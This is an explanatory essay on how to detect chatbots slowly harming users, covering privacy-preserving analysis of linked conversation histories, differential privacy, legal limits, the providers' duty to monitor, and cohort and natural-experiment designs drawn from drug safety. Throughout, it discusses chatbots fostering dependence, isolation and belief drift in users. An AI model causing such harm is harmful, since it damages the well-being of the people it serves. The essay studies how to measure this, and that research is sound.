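To find out whether a chatbot is slowly harming someone, an investigator needs that person's *trajectory*, the sequence of their conversations or measured states over time. The investigator also needs an outcome to compare it with, such as a diagnosis or repeated answers to a questionnaire. Together, these would be among the most intrusive records a company could hold. They might include a year of late-night messages about a marriage, the names of the people mentioned, and the date the user first saw a psychiatrist.

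Some companies have dealt with the conflict by not linking conversations. Sharma and colleagues write that privacy restrictions limited their study of disempowerment to single transcripts. For some of its published usage statistics, OpenAI removes personal details from each message and separates it from the user's account before a classifier labels it. After that, nobody can tell whether two messages came from the same person.

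Linking records from the same user is possible, though. Microsoft allowed Hicke and Tomlinson to follow nearly 12,000 people for six months. Software first removed details such as email addresses, anonymous codes identified the users, and the researchers reported only figures that covered more than 200 people.

### Clio, and what a user-level version would need

Sharma and colleagues used Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without anyone reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

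1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations that have similar answers.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

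Clio sorted 94% of nearly 20,000 invented transcripts into the right categories. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in its final output. But Clio's layered safeguards offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats and found that health details can leak despite such safeguards.

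To study harm that develops slowly, Clio would have to sample people instead of conversations, because a random 1% sample of conversations would include two or more from fewer than 3% of the people who use Claude once a week for six months. A model would then read each person's conversations in order and answer questions about change, such as whether the user mentioned friends less often by the end. Clio would then group people who had changed in similar ways.

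A long history is harder to hide in a group than a single conversation is. Suppose a million users each spend every month on one of ten equally popular topics. Over six months there are a million possible sequences of topics, and about 37% of users would have one that nobody else shares. Real topics are not equally popular, which makes people less distinctive, but a real history contains far more than six facts. A user-level Clio would therefore need vaguer summaries and larger minimum groups, and a harm that affected a few dozen people in the sample might be missed.

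Anthropic's current privacy argument also depends on not following users over time. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that combining several studies would not help anyone identify a user, because each study draws its own random sample from its own period. Anthropic would revisit that conclusion if it supported longitudinal research. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* also promises that Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. Having a model summarise six months of one person's conversations would be hard to reconcile with that promise, even if no human read the summary.

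### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* sets a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about one person. The analyst adds random noise to the result, enough that it would have been almost as likely had that person's data been missing. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one includes an extra person. A procedure *M* is differentially private with budget *ε* (epsilon) if, for every set of possible results *S*,

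P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*),

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. A smaller *ε* means more privacy. At *ε* = 0.5, one person's presence can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65. An outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that someone was in the data could be at most 62% sure after seeing the result.

If one person can change a count by at most 1, the analyst can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/*ε*. This distribution is symmetrical, with a sharp peak at zero. At *ε* = 0.5, the noise is within about 6 of zero 95% of the time. If the published figure is 1,203 users, the true count might be 1,200 or 1,207.

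*Urania* (2025) introduced the first differentially private system for summarising chatbot conversations. The system groups conversations using a private method, adds noise to each group's keyword counts, and has a language model write descriptions from those keywords alone. Google used it for *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of how people generate images.

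Urania's guarantee, however, covers only one conversation. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) points out that this sets no fixed limit for a person who has many. Someone who talks to a chatbot three times a week has 78 conversations in six months. With a privacy budget of 0.5 per conversation, that person's total can reach 39, which provides no meaningful protection. The guarantee is weakest for the heaviest users, whom research on slowly emerging harms most needs to include.

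Razeghi's solution adds up each user's contributions and caps that user's total before adding noise. The cap can distort a study of heavy use because it shrinks the largest contributions. It causes no distortion when each person's answer is yes or no, because nobody can contribute more than 1.

### Twenty-six counts or one

To show whether users are becoming more attached to its chatbot, a provider could publish the number of users whom a classifier flags for attachment each week for 26 weeks, with a privacy budget of 0.5 per count. The same person could appear in all 26 counts. Under *basic composition*, the rule that budgets for separate results add up, that person's total is 26 × 0.5 = 13. In the worst case, an outsider who was 50% sure that the person was in the data could become more than 99.999% sure.

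The provider could instead examine each user's whole six months and publish one number, such as how many users it flagged in more weeks during the second three months than during the first. One person can change that number by at most 1, so the total privacy budget is 0.5.

| Published result | Budget per number | Total budget for one user | Noise, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weekly counts | 0.5 | 13 | Within 6 users |
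| 26 weekly counts, more noise | 0.019 | 0.5 | Within 156 users |
| One count based on whole trajectories | 0.5 | 0.5 | Within 6 users |

The single number is also more useful than weekly counts, which don't show whether the same people stayed attached or new people replaced them. The provider could split it by age group without using more of the privacy budget, since each person belongs to only one group. Further questions about the same people would use more of the budget, and ten more at 0.5 each would bring the total to 5.5.

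Publishing is the easier part for a provider with millions of users, because noise of six users, or even 156, hardly matters when the true count is in the thousands.

Holding and linking the data is the harder problem. To calculate that one number, the provider has to keep six months of labels for every user under a stable identifier. Differential privacy limits what readers of the published result can learn, but it doesn't protect the stored labels from a thief, an employee who looks up a former partner, or a later decision to use them for advertising. Courts can also demand stored data. In 2025 an American judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted.

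### Keeping less data, or keeping it elsewhere

A provider could reduce each conversation to a few scores and delete the text. A thief would then get only the scores, though a weekly score for paranoia is still sensitive. But the provider could no longer check the scores for mistakes or rescore old conversations with a better classifier. This is a serious loss for detecting slow harm, because comparing conversations a year apart requires scoring them with the same measure.

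Another possibility is to leave the history with the user. Mitchell and colleagues suggest federated logging, in which data stays on people's devices, and *local* differential privacy, which adds the noise before anything reaches the provider. A phone could work out whether its owner's attachment had risen over six months, then report the true answer with a probability of 62% and the opposite answer otherwise. That gives *ε* = 0.5 even against the provider itself. Nobody can be sure what any one report means, but the provider can still estimate the overall rate:

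true share = (share reporting "yes" − 0.378) / 0.245

This protection makes the estimate much less accurate. With a million users, the estimated number of affected people would have a standard error of about 2,000, compared with about 3 if a trusted company held the data and added the noise itself. If 0.15% of users were affected, that would be only 1,500 people, which is less than the standard error. With 100 million users, the same rate would mean 150,000 affected people and a standard error of about 20,000, so the method could work for the largest providers.

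Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a similar system for businesses, due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. It stores data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, while Anthropic's safeguards still check for misuse. The same design could let a company monitor conversations for harm to users without storing them on its own systems, though this system isn't meant to detect such harm.

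### Sending the question to the data

The FDA built its Sentinel system to study drug safety using records that insurers and health care organisations do not want to pool. Each organisation keeps its data on its own computers and arranges a copy in a common format. When the FDA has a question, such as whether a new drug raises the risk of stroke, a coordinating centre writes one program and sends it to all of them. Each organisation runs the program on its own data and returns summary results, which the centre combines.

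Sentinel works because one insurer often knows both when a patient collected a drug and whether a hospital later treated that patient for a stroke. With chatbots, the AI company has the usage records, and an insurer, hospital or national health service has the diagnosis. Sending a program to each of them isn't enough, because someone has to match the people in one set of records to the people in the other.

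Harvard D3 describes a study of ChatGPT that examined users' employment and demographics through a *data clean room*. An outside vendor held the data, and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned totals. Results had to cover at least 100 users, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

Such an arrangement could use diagnoses instead of employment data, but the vendor would then have a list of who confides in a chatbot and who has been in a psychiatric hospital. A health regulator would have less commercial interest in the list than a private vendor, though many people would object to a government having it. Either could reduce the danger, but not remove it, by destroying the linked file after each study.

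A smaller study can avoid most of these difficulties by asking patients for permission. UCSF is planning a study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records. It will include only people with mental illness, so it can't show how often chatbot users become ill.

Medical records would reveal little about dependence or belief drift. Measuring those requires asking people the same questions repeatedly, which a provider can do itself. The privacy terms for Anthropic's interview studies allow Anthropic to compare one participant's answers across several studies and to combine them with summaries of Claude usage. A similar project could follow willing people for years without involving hospitals.

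### Donated conversations

Researchers can also get long-term records of a user's chats without the provider's cooperation. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, and the major assistants let users download their chat history, which they can then share with researchers. Mitchell and colleagues note that tools for donating anonymised chats are becoming more common.

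Donated chat histories have an advantage over planned studies because donors wrote their messages before anyone asked for them. People who know that researchers are recording them may use a chatbot differently.

Donated chats may not be representative because users choose whether to donate. In a hypothetical population of 100,000 users, 1,000 have become dependent on a chatbot, and 1% of the other 99,000 donate their chats. If dependent users are keen to tell their story and 5% of them donate, they make up 4.8% of donors. If they are embarrassed and only 0.2% donate, they make up 0.2% of donors. Their true share of users is 1% in both cases, but researchers can't tell from the donated chats alone whether dependent users are overrepresented or underrepresented. Researchers could invite a random sample of users to donate and give everyone invited a short questionnaire, including those who refuse,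 to see how donors and non-donors differ.

Donors can also delete whatever they find most shameful, which may be the most relevant part. Chat histories are full of information about other people, so someone who donates a year of conversations about a sibling shares private details about the sibling without their consent.

### Gaps in the record

Even a company that links all the data it has on each user will miss part of what its users do. People delete conversations, and several assistants offer temporary or incognito chats that never enter the user's history. Users are likely to choose these for their most private conversations, so the gaps are not random. Suppose someone has ten conversations a week, four of which show strong attachment to the chatbot, and then starts having three of those four as temporary chats. In the saved history, the share showing attachment falls from 40% to 14%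 (one in seven), so the user seems to be recovering when they have only stopped saving most of those conversations.

How long a company keeps a user's chats can depend on whether the user lets it train on them. Plushcap (2025) reports that Anthropic extended storage to five years for consumers who opt in to this. The company can therefore follow these users longest, but people who are comfortable with training may confide different things from those who aren't.

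People also use more than one product. If a lonely user moves from ChatGPT to a companion app, it looks like a recovery in OpenAI's data and a new customer in the app's. Someone with separate work and personal accounts appears as two users, and a family sharing an account appears as one. Hicke and Tomlinson identified Copilot users by logins and cookies, so someone who didn't log in and cleared their cookies could be counted as a new user.

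Matching people across companies would close some of these gaps, but it would require an identifier that follows a person from one assistant to the next. It is probably better to accept the gaps and ask a sample of users which other assistants they use.

### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data, including mental health data, as a special category that organisations may not process unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The EU's Court of Justice interprets the category broadly. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it ruled that orders for non-prescription medicines were health data, even though the buyer might not be the person taking them. A classifier's "possible psychosis" label on a user's account would very likely count too, even if the label was wrong.

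The exceptions do not include a company's ordinary interest in improving its product. One exception covers public health, such as the safety of medicines and medical devices, but it requires a specific law as its basis. Drug companies are subject to such laws, but no equivalent requires chatbot providers to look for harms that develop slowly. The exception for scientific research also requires a basis in EU or national law. For routine monitoring, a provider would mostly have to rely on the user's explicit consent.

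Requiring consent brings back the problem of self-selection, and consent given at the start of a long study may stop reflecting what the person wants. Someone who agreed in January may have become paranoid about surveillance by June. Mitchell and colleagues recommend *dynamic consent*, which lets participants revise their choices during a study. This respects participants, but it may cause a study of delusions to lose people just as they become unwell.

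The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. Anthropic's appendix lists three tests from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board: the data must not single anyone out, must not be matchable to other information about the same person, and must not support specific conclusions about an individual. A total with random noise added can pass all three. A file of individual users' histories would usually fail the first, because so many histories are unique. The provider also needs a legal basis for calculating the anonymous total from personal data.

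The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its main health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it doesn't normally cover what people tell a general-purpose chatbot. Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further and covers health information that a company infers with an algorithm.

Outside researchers have few rights to this data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's mental well-being. This right covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated it as one of those platforms or search engines. Otherwise, the company decides whether to share the data.

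Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each wrote questions for Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, to apply to roughly 250,000 conversations. The teams received only totals and descriptions of groups, and Anthropic could not block findings for being inconvenient. Each study sampled conversations from a single window in April and May, so none could follow a person for months.

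Privacy also made the scheme's errors harder to find. The results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions, and nobody could read the conversations to check the answers. The teams practised on WildChat, where they could check, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories with Claude's users. According to Anthropic's appendix, a model told to name a problem in every conversation will always find one. A model asked how each user's dependence had changed would be just as likely to invent a change, so it has to be allowed to answer "no change" or "can't tell".

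### Whether providers have a duty to look

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that providers owe their users a duty to monitor for gradual harm. Lange draws on the law on *fiduciaries*, people such as trustees who make decisions on someone else's behalf. A provider controls how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users can't inspect those decisions, and they come to rely on the assistant over months. By designing a product to seem attentive to the user's interests, the provider has in effect undertaken to serve those interests.

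A fiduciary has a duty of care, which includes finding out what a competent person in that position would need to know. Someone reading their own conversations one at a time is unlikely to notice months of drift, but the provider could see it in its data. Lange therefore holds that a provider that could detect such a pattern and doesn't is failing its users, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. The duty requires only reasonable efforts, and Lange wants independent reviewers to check any claim that monitoring would be too difficult or expensive.

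Critics doubt that technology companies can be fiduciaries, given their commercial interests, and worry that the label could displace stronger regulation. Even if the critics are right, chatbot providers still have reason to look for harms that emerge over time. Drug companies have to watch for late side effects because they sell the product and are well placed to notice them, and chatbot providers are in a similar position.

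The more serious objection is that monitoring is itself a harm. Lange concedes that a duty to know gives the provider more power over the user. Everyone monitored loses some privacy, but only the few at risk can benefit. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that even Clio might seem invasive and erode users' trust.

Monitoring may also deter people from seeking help. Suppose 10,000 people a week tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and news of monitoring makes 5% of them stop. Those 500 people lose whatever support the chatbot gave them, including any encouragement to call a crisis line. The provider would also record a 5% fall in suicidal conversations and might mistake it for an improvement. The real percentage is unknown, and it probably depends on what people expect to happen after a classifier flags them, since being counted in a national total is much less frightening than having one's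 family called.

The objection is therefore much stronger against acting on individual trajectories than against publishing totals. If a total showed that people withdrew from their friends more often after a memory feature was introduced, the provider could change the feature without knowing who had withdrawn. Helping a particular person requires identifying them, and when a sign is rare, most of the people a classifier flags may be well. Lange's proposals include both kinds of monitoring, but the case for monitoring totals is considerably better.

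Consent makes individual monitoring easier to defend. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults choose someone they trust to be told about signs of trouble. Automated systems and trained reviewers decide when to notify that person. A user could sign up while well, as some psychiatric patients agree in advance to what should happen in a crisis. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces updates that help the model detect risk as it emerges over time, which can improve its replies without alerting anyone else.

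Providers already trace conversations to accounts when they suspect users of breaking the rules. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. Tracing a spammer is easier to justify than tracing a lonely user, because the spammer threatens other people. But a provider that can trace spammers can't claim to be technically unable to follow an account over time. It could use the same capability to calculate a few totals from users' full conversation histories, under outside supervision, and then delete the linked data.

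## Cohorts and natural experiments

Between May 1999 and September 2004, more than 80 million people took rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. Both are common among the older people who often take painkillers for arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had a heart attack had little reason to blame the drug. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, list common events among those that spontaneous reports detect poorly.

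According to *Reverse translation of adverse event reports*, heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of rofecoxib reports from 1999 onwards, which hinted at the danger. But the reports couldn't show how many of those patients would have had a heart attack anyway, and lawyers submitted a growing number of the reports after a worrying trial result in 2000.

Comparisons between groups of patients showed that the painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, as Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) recount in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* In the 2000 trial, 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. Rofecoxib's label carried a warning from April 2002. In September 2004, a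 trial against a placebo found more heart attacks and strokes among patients on rofecoxib after 18 months of treatment, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug that month.

Loneliness, low mood and changes of opinion are common even among people who have never used a chatbot. To find out whether chatbots cause more of them, investigators need a *cohort*, a defined group of people followed over time to see who develops an outcome. Investigators choose in advance whom to follow and what to ask, whereas a search of old health records limits them to what clinicians wrote down.

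### Designing a chatbot cohort

A good cohort starts with new users, because people harmed by a product may stop using it. In an invented example, 1,000 people start using a companion app, and 100 of them become isolated within three months. Sixty of those 100 then quit, as do 90 of the other 900. A researcher who surveys the remaining 850 users finds only 40 isolated people, or 4.7%, although 10% of the original group became isolated.

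New users are becoming hard to find because more than a billion people already use chatbots. Researchers could instead enrol people who are starting a new kind of use, such as trying their first companion app or turning on memory for the first time.

In a cohort study, researchers would measure loneliness, mood, social contact, beliefs and skills before participants start using an AI assistant. They would then record each person's model version, memory setting and weekly hours, preferably from account data. Without these records, researchers can miss a change in the product. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and could not tell whether the company had changed its chatbots in between.

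The comparison group should consist of people who had similar reasons to use a chatbot but didn't. Drug researchers often choose patients who take a different drug for the same condition. For a companion app, the equivalent might be people who went looking for company in the same month and joined a club or an online game instead. Relying on one such group is risky, as the naproxen case shows, because a difference between two products can come from either of them. A second group that started nothing new would help determine which product caused the difference.

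Everyone in the study would then answer the same questionnaires every month or so. Mitchell and colleagues list scales already validated on large populations, including measures of social detachment, attachment and personal values. Newer scales cover compulsive chatbot use and unhealthy emotional attachment to a chatbot. The wording has to stay the same from one survey to the next. Zhang and colleagues first asked people for their main reason for using chatbots and a year later asked them to rate several reasons separately, which limits the comparison between the two surveys. The study would also need to test skills directly, without the chatbot, because people can misjudge their own ability.

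Many participants will drop out. Of the 1,182 people in the first Character.AI survey, only 439 (37%) completed the second, largely because about 60% of the original group had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavier users and people with higher initial well-being were more likely to be missing. The researchers used a standard correction, which adjusts the results using each person's chance of returning, estimated from their first answers. This can't fully correct for anything that happened later, such as a participant becoming unwell in the eighth month and no longer answering. Investigators can reduce the problem by keeping several ways to reach each person, continuing to survey those who quit the app, and asking dropouts for a single final answer.

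### Which came first

Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more. Epidemiologists call this *reverse causation*, because the supposed outcome leads to the exposure. For example, someone might fall out with friends in February, start talking to a chatbot every night in March, and report severe loneliness in June. Surveys in January and June would show a contented person who took up heavy chatbot use and became lonely. Monthly surveys would show that the loneliness came first.

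Each part of the design deals with some of the problem.

| Design choice | Effect on reverse causation | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring loneliness before first use | Lets investigators compare people who started out equally lonely | Loneliness that begins later and then increases use |
| Surveying every month | Shows whether use or loneliness rose first | A third cause, such as losing a job, that raises use at once and loneliness more slowly |
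| Comparing with people who sought company elsewhere | Gives both groups a similar motive | Differences between people who choose a chatbot and people who choose a club |
| Recording life events | Lets investigators adjust for a bereavement or breakup | Events that participants don't mention |

Random assignment would remove most of these doubts, but few people would agree to use or give up an AI companion for two years as part of a study.

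### How many people

Some outcomes either happen or don't, such as admission to hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people, where *p*₁ is the rate in the comparison group and *p*₂ is the rate among chatbot users.

| Rate without the chatbot | Rate with it | People needed per group |
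|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

A university could run a study that detects a doubling from 1%. Detecting a doubling from 0.01% requires 470,000 people in total, so it would probably take a provider or a national health service, and linking their data is difficult. The first row shows a different kind of harm, a common problem that becomes slightly more common. Detecting it requires more people than detecting a doubling from 1%, although the harm would affect twice as many users.

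Studies that measure questionnaire scores need fewer people because everyone contributes a measurement. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,570 people per group. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score reduces the number to about 800. Studies also have to recruit extra people to allow for dropout. If 37% of people return, as in the Character.AI survey, a study that needs 2,300 people per group at the end has to start with about 6,200.

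### Two panels over a year

The longest studies of chatbot users so far nearly match this design. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) gives further details in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys. At each survey, between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially, for example to chat regularly or ask for advice on life decisions.

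Participants who felt more emotionally isolated tended to report more social chatbot use four months later. Those whose chatbot use increased also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. This suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other. The researchers also asked about events such as breakups and moves, which makes some alternative explanations less likely.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. On both measures, people who felt more isolated or less connected went on to use chatbots more. Chatbot use predicted later isolation only when they used a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader scale of social connection, it did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. In Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is a more stable trait, so any effect would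 show first in feelings of isolation. That explanation is reasonable, but a single question is also noisier than a full scale, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

In the Character.AI survey, people who used chatbots intensively at the start mostly still did a year later. That continued use was associated with less time with other people in person and with lower well-being. Through this indirect path, each additional standard deviation of initial intensity corresponded to a small decrease in well-being, about 0.03 standard deviations. Initial use had no significant direct association with later well-being.

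Zhang and colleagues suggest that companion chatbots may displace human contact. However, they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they can't determine which changed first. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year could have become unhappy and turned to a chatbot as a result. The study also missed anyone who was harmed early and left, because every participant had already used Character.AI for more than a month when they joined, and about half had used it for more than a year.

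The survey gives some evidence that people's relationships with chatbots change. Among the 331 people who were still using them at the end, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. A provider that classified users once, by their reason for signing up, would miss some who later began to treat the product as a companion.

### Two weeks with a role-play companion

Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, measured people much more often but for only two weeks. They studied 102 adults in Australia who already used role-play companions, which are chatbots that stay in character as someone such as a friend, mentor or lover. The researchers built their own platform using GPT-4.1 and characters based on popular ones from Character.AI. Participants talked to a character for about ten minutes a day for seven days, then stopped for seven. They rated their mood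 with emojis three times a day during the first week and answered a depression questionnaire at the start, after one week and after two.

A program sorted the participants by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety. It placed 57 people in a healthy group, 12 in a mainly anxious group, 10 in a mildly distressed group and 23 in a group with high scores on all three.

Mood tended to improve during each day's conversations, but the anxious group's mood fell over the week, with a significant decline between the first and sixth days. Depression scores fell during the week in the mildly distressed group and in the group with high scores on all three measures, but rose again in the mildly distressed group after the conversations stopped. Deng and colleagues conclude that short-term relief can hide longer-term deterioration.

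The evidence for this rebound is weak. It comes from ten people, and the reported *Z* value of 1.05 doesn't match the reported *p* value of 0.040, since a *Z* of 1.05 normally corresponds to a *p* of about 0.29. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the initial improvement may have been ordinary recovery from a bad day.

Even a real rebound could have a harmless explanation. If depression returned to its starting level, the companion had provided relief that ended when the conversations did. It would be evidence of harm if people ended up worse off than similar people who had never used the companion.

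OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 24% of the healthy group's exchanges, mostly for violence or harassment, compared with 6% to 11% in the other groups. A provider that monitored for harm by counting flagged messages would have focused most on the people whose mood was most stable.

### Duller intuition at work

The best long-term evidence on loss of skill comes from a study of a hospital tool that isn't a chatbot. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year studying a system that drafts radiation plans for cancer patients at a North American hospital group with five sites. Clinicians review each draft and can change it. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists (specialists who design the plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which staff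 explained their reasoning as they worked.

The system succeeded by the usual measures, with planning 15% faster and staff feeling more confident. After a few months, though, some clinicians worried that they were approving plans too quickly or accepting suggestions they couldn't explain. One said, "My intuition is rusting." Ehsan and colleagues call this gradual dulling of judgement "intuition rust" and describe it as a harm without early symptoms, because the hospital's performance figures would not reveal it.

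The study was qualitative, so it documents a sense of decline but does not measure how much skill anyone lost. The researchers also added a feature that showed colleagues' earlier decisions and reasons in response to the staff's concerns, which may have changed how people used the system. To measure the loss, investigators could ask clinicians to plan a set of cases without the tool before it arrives, repeat the exercise every few months, and compare the results with those from hospitals that don't have it yet.

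These clinicians could notice a decline because they had once done the work unaided. Trainees who have always had the tool may never build the skill, and they have no earlier unaided performance to compare with, so a study of trainees would need a comparison group that learns without the tool.

### Separate baselines by age

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) proposes evaluating AI systems separately for six stages of life: ages 0 to 7, 8 to 12, 13 to 17, 18 to 25, 26 to 64, and 65 and over. Each stage has its own warning signs. For teenagers, these include how long they take to end a session and how much of their social contact is with AI. For people aged 18 to 25, evaluators would track how well they perform tasks unaided. For older adults, evaluators would check whether AI is replacing human company and whether users are coming to trust its answers more or less than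 their accuracy warrants.

A cohort study needs a separate baseline and comparison group for each age group. A 14-year-old's moods, friendships and opinions can change a great deal in a year without any chatbot. If investigators judged teenagers against the changes usual in adults, they could mistake normal development for harm. Using the wrong baseline could also hide a real effect in older people, whose circle of friends often shrinks with age.

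Williams and Scurrell base their framework on developmental research and reported incidents, and present some of it as hypotheses. Testing it would be expensive, because detecting an increase from 1% to 2% in each of six age groups would take about 28,000 people in total, before allowing for dropout. Testing six groups also makes false alarms more likely, so investigators should decide in advance which comparisons matter most.

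### Comparing people with themselves

Another way to deal with differences between users and non-users is to compare each person with themselves at another time. Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested this *self-controlled* design on British medical records from the years when rofecoxib was on sale. For each patient who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure, they checked whether the patient had taken rofecoxib in the three months before the event and in up to four earlier three-month periods. Patients had taken rofecoxib in 42% of the periods just before the event and 29% of the earlier ones, which corresponded to an 83% higher risk after adjusting for age.

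The researchers also compared 3,218 patients who had such an event with 10,745 similar patients who hadn't. That conventional analysis put the increase at 18% for current users compared with past users. The self-controlled analysis would have detected the risk two years after rofecoxib's launch, and the conventional one after three.

For chatbots, investigators could take people admitted to hospital for psychosis and compare each person's use in the two weeks before admission with their use in an earlier two-week period. If 40 patients were heavy users only in the later period and 20 only in the earlier one, the estimated odds ratio would be 40/20 = 2, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 3.4. Patients who were heavy users in both periods or in neither don't affect the estimate. A lifelong tendency to loneliness or a family history of psychosis can't explain the result, because it was present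 in both periods.

Anything that changed between the two periods can still bias the comparison. The early stages of psychosis may keep someone awake and talking to a chatbot, which would be reverse causation. General growth in use also inflates the estimate, because it makes people more likely to be heavy users in the later period. This may be why the rofecoxib estimate was nearly a fourfold risk after two years, while prescriptions were still rising, and fell to 1.83 over the whole period. Investigators can correct for the trend by making the same comparison in people who had no psychosis. If 30 of them were heavy users only in the later fortnight and 20 only in the earlier one, growth alone produces a ratio of 1.5. Dividing the psychosis estimate of 2 by 1.5 lowers it to 1.33.

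The design works best when the exposure comes and goes and the outcome happens suddenly. When harm builds gradually, it can make a harmful exposure look protective. For example, a user's loneliness score might rise by one point in each of six months of heavy use, from 0 to 6, then stay at 6 during six months of light use. The average score is 3.5 in the heavy months and 6 in the light ones, so heavy use appears to reduce loneliness. The design is still useful for sudden events that may follow a slow decline, such as a hospital admission.

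### Changes that users did not choose

Sometimes a company or government changes how people use a chatbot for reasons unrelated to any one user. In such a *natural experiment*, reverse causation is less of a problem, because a user's loneliness doesn't determine when a company retires a model. Investigators compare outcomes before and after the change, but they also need a comparison group that the change didn't affect, in case outcomes would have shifted without it.

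The most detailed example concerns the companion app Replika. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority took action against it, and the company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users the day before began changing the subject. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika in January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts from 24 to 60.

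The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the change. It had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, and it fell by 4 points after an unrelated Replika update in June 2023, so the reaction is hard to attribute to the season or to a general dislike of updates. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. If those percentages apply to the same collection, the number of such posts rose from about four to 63.

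This is good evidence that losing a companion distressed some users, which is one sign of emotional dependence. It can't show whether months with Replika had made them lonelier before the change. The forums also became about four times as busy, so many of the later posts may have come from people who joined in because they were upset.

ChatGPT users reacted similarly when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,898 posts on the forum in the following week. Of these, 1,332 were complaints about the new model, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations, and at least 406 of the complaints involved therapy, companionship or emotional loss. OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would permanently retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February, according to documents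 listed in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

No published study appears to have measured users' loneliness or social contact before and after the retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) noted in March that no study had tested the claims behind the protests. The table gives invented loneliness scores, out of 100, for the kind of study that could have measured this change.

| | Before the announcement | Two weeks after retirement | Six months after |
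|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users of GPT-4o | 50 | 54 | 46 |
| Users of other models | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Difference between the groups' changes | | +4 | −3 |

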